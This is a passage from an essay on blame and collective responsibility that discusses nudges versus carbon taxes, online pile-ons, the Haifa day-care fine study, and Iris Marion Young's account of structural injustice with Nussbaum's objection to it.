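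Parker and Davies note that people defend blame-free medicine on two grounds, that blame is unjust because the system causes most errors and that it is unsafe because it makes people hide them. They reply that hospitals can hold someone responsible without blaming her, which they take to mean concluding that her character is seriously flawed. In their view, a doctor who could have foreseen and avoided an error should explain it and perhaps apologise. They would hold a senior doctor more responsible than a junior one for the same decision, since she knows more and has more control. Tigard defends blame itself, arguing that guilt, regret and remorse have an important place in medicine. But a nurse who fears for her job may see little difference between a manager who blames her and one who only holds her responsible.

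The case for protecting people who report their own violations from punishment is much weaker when they defected on purpose. A skipper who nets a protected species by accident may throw the dead fish overboard if reporting them would bring a fine, so the fishery has good reason to promise not to fine him. The same promise is no use with a skipper who hunts that species, because he was never going to report his catch. Pilots will also be careful even if nobody blames them, because their own lives are at risk, whereas a skipper who takes too much gains by it.

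### Rules drop out of sight

Even accurate blame can make people focus on who behaved badly and overlook the rules that rewarded it. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein criticised their own field for a similar mistake in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They had long believed that governments could solve many social problems cheaply by helping individuals to choose better. They use "i-frame" for the view that a problem such as obesity or pollution is a matter of individual choices, and "s-frame" for the view that it is a matter of the system of laws, prices and institutions in which people choose.

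Chater and Loewenstein now think that individual remedies have had disappointingly small effects. More seriously, they argue that these remedies draw attention and support away from regulation and taxes, which is why companies that oppose regulation like to promote them. In the 2000s, for instance, the oil company BP encouraged people to calculate their personal carbon footprints. Drinks and packaging companies helped to fund Keep America Beautiful, which told viewers in a 1971 television advertisement, "People start pollution. People can stop it." Some of the same companies fought laws that would have required deposits on bottles.

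Loewenstein had tested part of this argument in 2019 with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. Participants said whether they would introduce a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Some could also introduce a green-energy "nudge", which would enroll households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. In later experiments, some participants considered the nudge before the tax and others after it. The table shows the share who supported the tax.

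| Experiment | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also available, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Experiment that stressed how much the tax would cost | 45% | 26% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Last experiment | 70% | 60% |
| Last experiment, with a warning that the nudge would do little | 70% | 72% |

A nudge to save for retirement did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The researchers think the green nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem painlessly. Their last experiment suggests a remedy. When participants learned how little the nudge would achieve, their support for the tax recovered, and they liked the nudge no less.

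Nobody in these experiments blamed anyone, and the nudge was itself a government policy, so the results don't show whether criticising a Sunday driver makes her less willing to vote for a fuel tax. Studies of personal action come closer to that question, but their results are mixed. Seth Werfel found in 2017 that people in Japan became less supportive of a carbon tax after ticking off the steps they had taken to save energy. In 2025, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues taught Americans which personal choices cut emissions most. Participants became more committed to those choices but less committed to collective action such as voting and marching.

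By contrast, Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded in 2021 that asking people to think about their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy, and sometimes increased it. Attari, Weber and David Krantz had also found that audiences were more willing to support a climate policy if its advocate had a small carbon footprint. Whether personal action weakens or strengthens support for a law may depend on whether people see it as a substitute for the law or as a sign of commitment.

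If a critic tells a driver that a fuel tax would do far more than one Sunday without driving, the driver has less reason to think she has done her part by staying at home. Critics can also blame individuals for how they try to influence the rules. Criticising an executive who pays lobbyists to defeat the tax, for example, draws attention to the tax.

### When fair criticism adds up to too much

Suppose a visitor drops a wrapper in a park, somebody films her, and 50,000 strangers write to tell her she behaved badly. Each message is true and fairly mild, but together they may lead to her losing her job and sleeping badly for months, which is far too harsh a punishment for littering.

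Garcia's main example of this problem in *Individually fitting but collectively unfitting blame* (2023) is online blame. Philosophers commonly hold that the badness of what someone did limits how intensely others may fittingly blame her. Garcia suggests that it also limits how many instances of blame are fitting, so the total can be excessive even if each critic's blame is fitting.

One might object that large numbers don't make other fitting attitudes excessive. If a million people mourn a singer, nobody thinks half of them should stop. If 50,000 people disapprove of the visitor without telling her, they don't harm her. Perhaps each person's blame remains fitting and only the harm from expressing it is excessive. Both views support much the same practical advice, which is to check whether others have already made the point before repeating it.

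The critics are like Glover's bandits, who each took a single bean from every plate. Each critic can say that the visitor would have suffered just as much without their own message, but someone who rejects that excuse from the Sunday driver should reject it here too. Second-order free riding usually leaves too few people willing to criticise a defector. Online, however, criticism takes a few seconds and may win approval from people who already agree, so there can easily be too much of it.

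Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin studied how pile-ons look to other people in six experiments with 3,377 participants, published in 2018. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Moral Outrage Goes Viral, It Can Come Across as Bullying*, participants saw a photograph of a charity worker pretending to shout and making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence at a military cemetery. They admired a lone commenter who condemned her, but thought less of the same commenter when many others had joined in. They thought less of even the first person to comment because of what strangers wrote later. Participants had less sympathy for a white supremacist than for other offenders, yet still saw a mass of comments against him as bullying.

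The effect was modest. In *Bad Mobs of Good People*, Neuroskeptic estimates it at about half a point on a seven-point scale when ten people commented instead of two, and notes that real mobs are much bigger. Participants who had written their own condemnation did not share the onlookers' doubts, so people who join a pile-on may not realise how it looks from outside.

In later experiments, more comments made onlookers angrier at the offender but also more sympathetic to her, and the two reactions largely cancelled out. Sawaoka warns that outrage may lose its influence when there is too much of it. But these experiments measured onlookers' opinions of an offender, not whether the onlookers would avoid doing the same thing themselves, and fear of a pile-on may well deter some people.

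Pile-ons would be an unfair way to deter litterers. If littering saves a visitor trouble worth 12 tokens and one litterer in 10,000 faces a pile-on, the pile-on has to be as bad as losing more than 120,000 tokens for littering to leave a visitor worse off on average. One person would then suffer enormously to deter the rest. A warden who gave every litterer a mild rebuke could deter littering just as well without ruining anyone.

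### When a fine becomes a price

A fine may prevent such excesses, because everyone knows in advance how large it is, but it may also lead people to stop seeing an act as wrong once they can pay for it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children after closing time and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week.

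| | Weeks 1–4, no fine yet | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late collections more than doubled, and they stayed at the new level after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that parents concluded from the 10-shekel fine that the centre would do nothing worse. Before the fine, they may have feared that it would eventually expel a child whose parents were often late, because their contract didn't mention lateness. When the fine ended, they had no reason to start fearing this again.

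The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before the fine, a teacher who stayed behind was doing parents a favour, and decent people don't take advantage of favours. Afterwards, she seemed to be providing a service at a price. The price was also reasonable, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. But the money went to the owner, not to the teachers who stayed behind.

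Suppose coming late is worth 12 shekels to a father, but he would find the teacher's disapproval as bad as losing 15, so he comes on time. With a fine of 10, coming late would be as bad as losing 25 if he still felt embarrassed. But if he feels he has paid for the extra time and is no longer embarrassed, he loses only the 10 shekels, so he comes late. If the embarrassment doesn't return when the fine ends, he can then come late with neither a fine nor embarrassment to deter him.

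Fines for lateness can work. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced one at its 32 children's leisure centres in 2013, and late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town consulted parents first and stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. These features address both explanations for what happened in Haifa, because parents knew that something worse could follow and heard why lateness was wrong. The study compares one year with the next and has no comparison town, so something else may have contributed to the fall. In later online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people also said that a fine would make them more punctual.

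Charging people for a harm instead of blaming them can work well. If parents who collected their children late paid enough to hire a willing evening teacher, nobody would have much reason to complain about them. A carbon tax similarly lets people pollute as long as they pay for the damage. Charging works badly when money can't repair the harm. If skippers are willing to pay a fee to catch the last breeding fish in a lake, the fish will still die out.

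### Iris Marion Young's alternative

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted people to act against injustice without first settling whose fault it was. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds that landlords want three months' rent in advance, and she faces homelessness. Everyone she deals with obeys the law, and most treat her decently.

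Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice. It results from many people, including developers, landlords, planners and other tenants, pursuing their own aims within accepted rules. Blaming one landlord for it would be unfair to him and would excuse everyone else. Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes. No one can do that alone, so each has to work with others.

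This is a form of what philosophers call forward-looking responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it concerns what we can expect an agent to do to remedy a harm and prevent another, and it need not involve blame. It raises the problem of how to decide who should do what. The responsibility could go to the people who caused the harm or to the people best able to stop it. Sometimes no organisation yet exists that could do the job.

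Young proposes that people consider their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In the clothing trade, a large retailer has the power to change conditions in its suppliers' factories, while a single shopper has hardly any. Well-off shoppers are privileged because they benefit from cheap clothes and could afford to pay more. The workers have the strongest interest in change, so Young includes them among those responsible. Unions, churches and student groups have collective ability because they are already organised and can act sooner than strangers can.

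She did not want to abolish blame. A factory manager who locks the fire exits has done something wrong, and the law should punish him. But she thought that when people are blamed for a structural injustice, they defend themselves or blame someone else. Those who accept the blame may become preoccupied with their own guilt and forget the people who need help. She still thought we could criticise people who do nothing or too little about the injustice.

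Young's approach has an advantage in large collective action problems, because a campaigner can ask the Sunday driver to support better buses without proving that one drive did any harm. But it is open to the same objection as Baylor Johnson's duty to seek an agreement, which is that one more campaigner makes no difference either. Young also counts the victims among the responsible, which is uncomfortable. Garment workers may know best what needs to change, but a worker who could lose her job for joining a union has a far better excuse for not acting than a shopper who can't be bothered to sign a letter.

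### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum admired Young's book and wrote its foreword, but she objected to Young's view that people shouldn't be blamed for neglecting this kind of responsibility. Suppose a well-paid shopper has a responsibility this year to help improve conditions in clothing factories. She has time and money, and a local group would welcome her help, but she does nothing. On Young's view, she still has a responsibility to help next year, but nobody should blame her for doing nothing this year. Since the same is true every year, she can neglect her responsibility for the rest of her life without ever becoming blameworthy.

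Nussbaum thinks that, on this view, having a responsibility would make no sense. If someone ought to take up a task and lets the time for it pass, she is at fault for not having done it. The shopper is therefore to blame, in retrospect, for refusing to help when she could have, though not for the factories, which she did not build and could not have closed.

A defender of Young could answer that people have a lot of choice in how they meet this responsibility. The shopper might campaign for better housing instead of safer factories, and might do more in some years than in others, so no single missed meeting proves that she has failed. This makes it harder to say exactly when she becomes blameworthy, but it doesn't show that she never does. Nefsky's Ms Lavish had similar freedom over which Sundays to drive, and she still clearly failed to keep her emissions low.

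Young's other defence is that blame makes people defensive and self-absorbed. That may be a good reason not to shout at the shopper, especially if she might still join the group next month. But it does not affect whether she deserves blame, and it gives her no excuse when she looks back on her own inaction. If the skippers at the lake have met every winter for ten years to discuss a catch limit, and one who lives next door has never come, the others can invite him again without pretending he has done nothing wrong.
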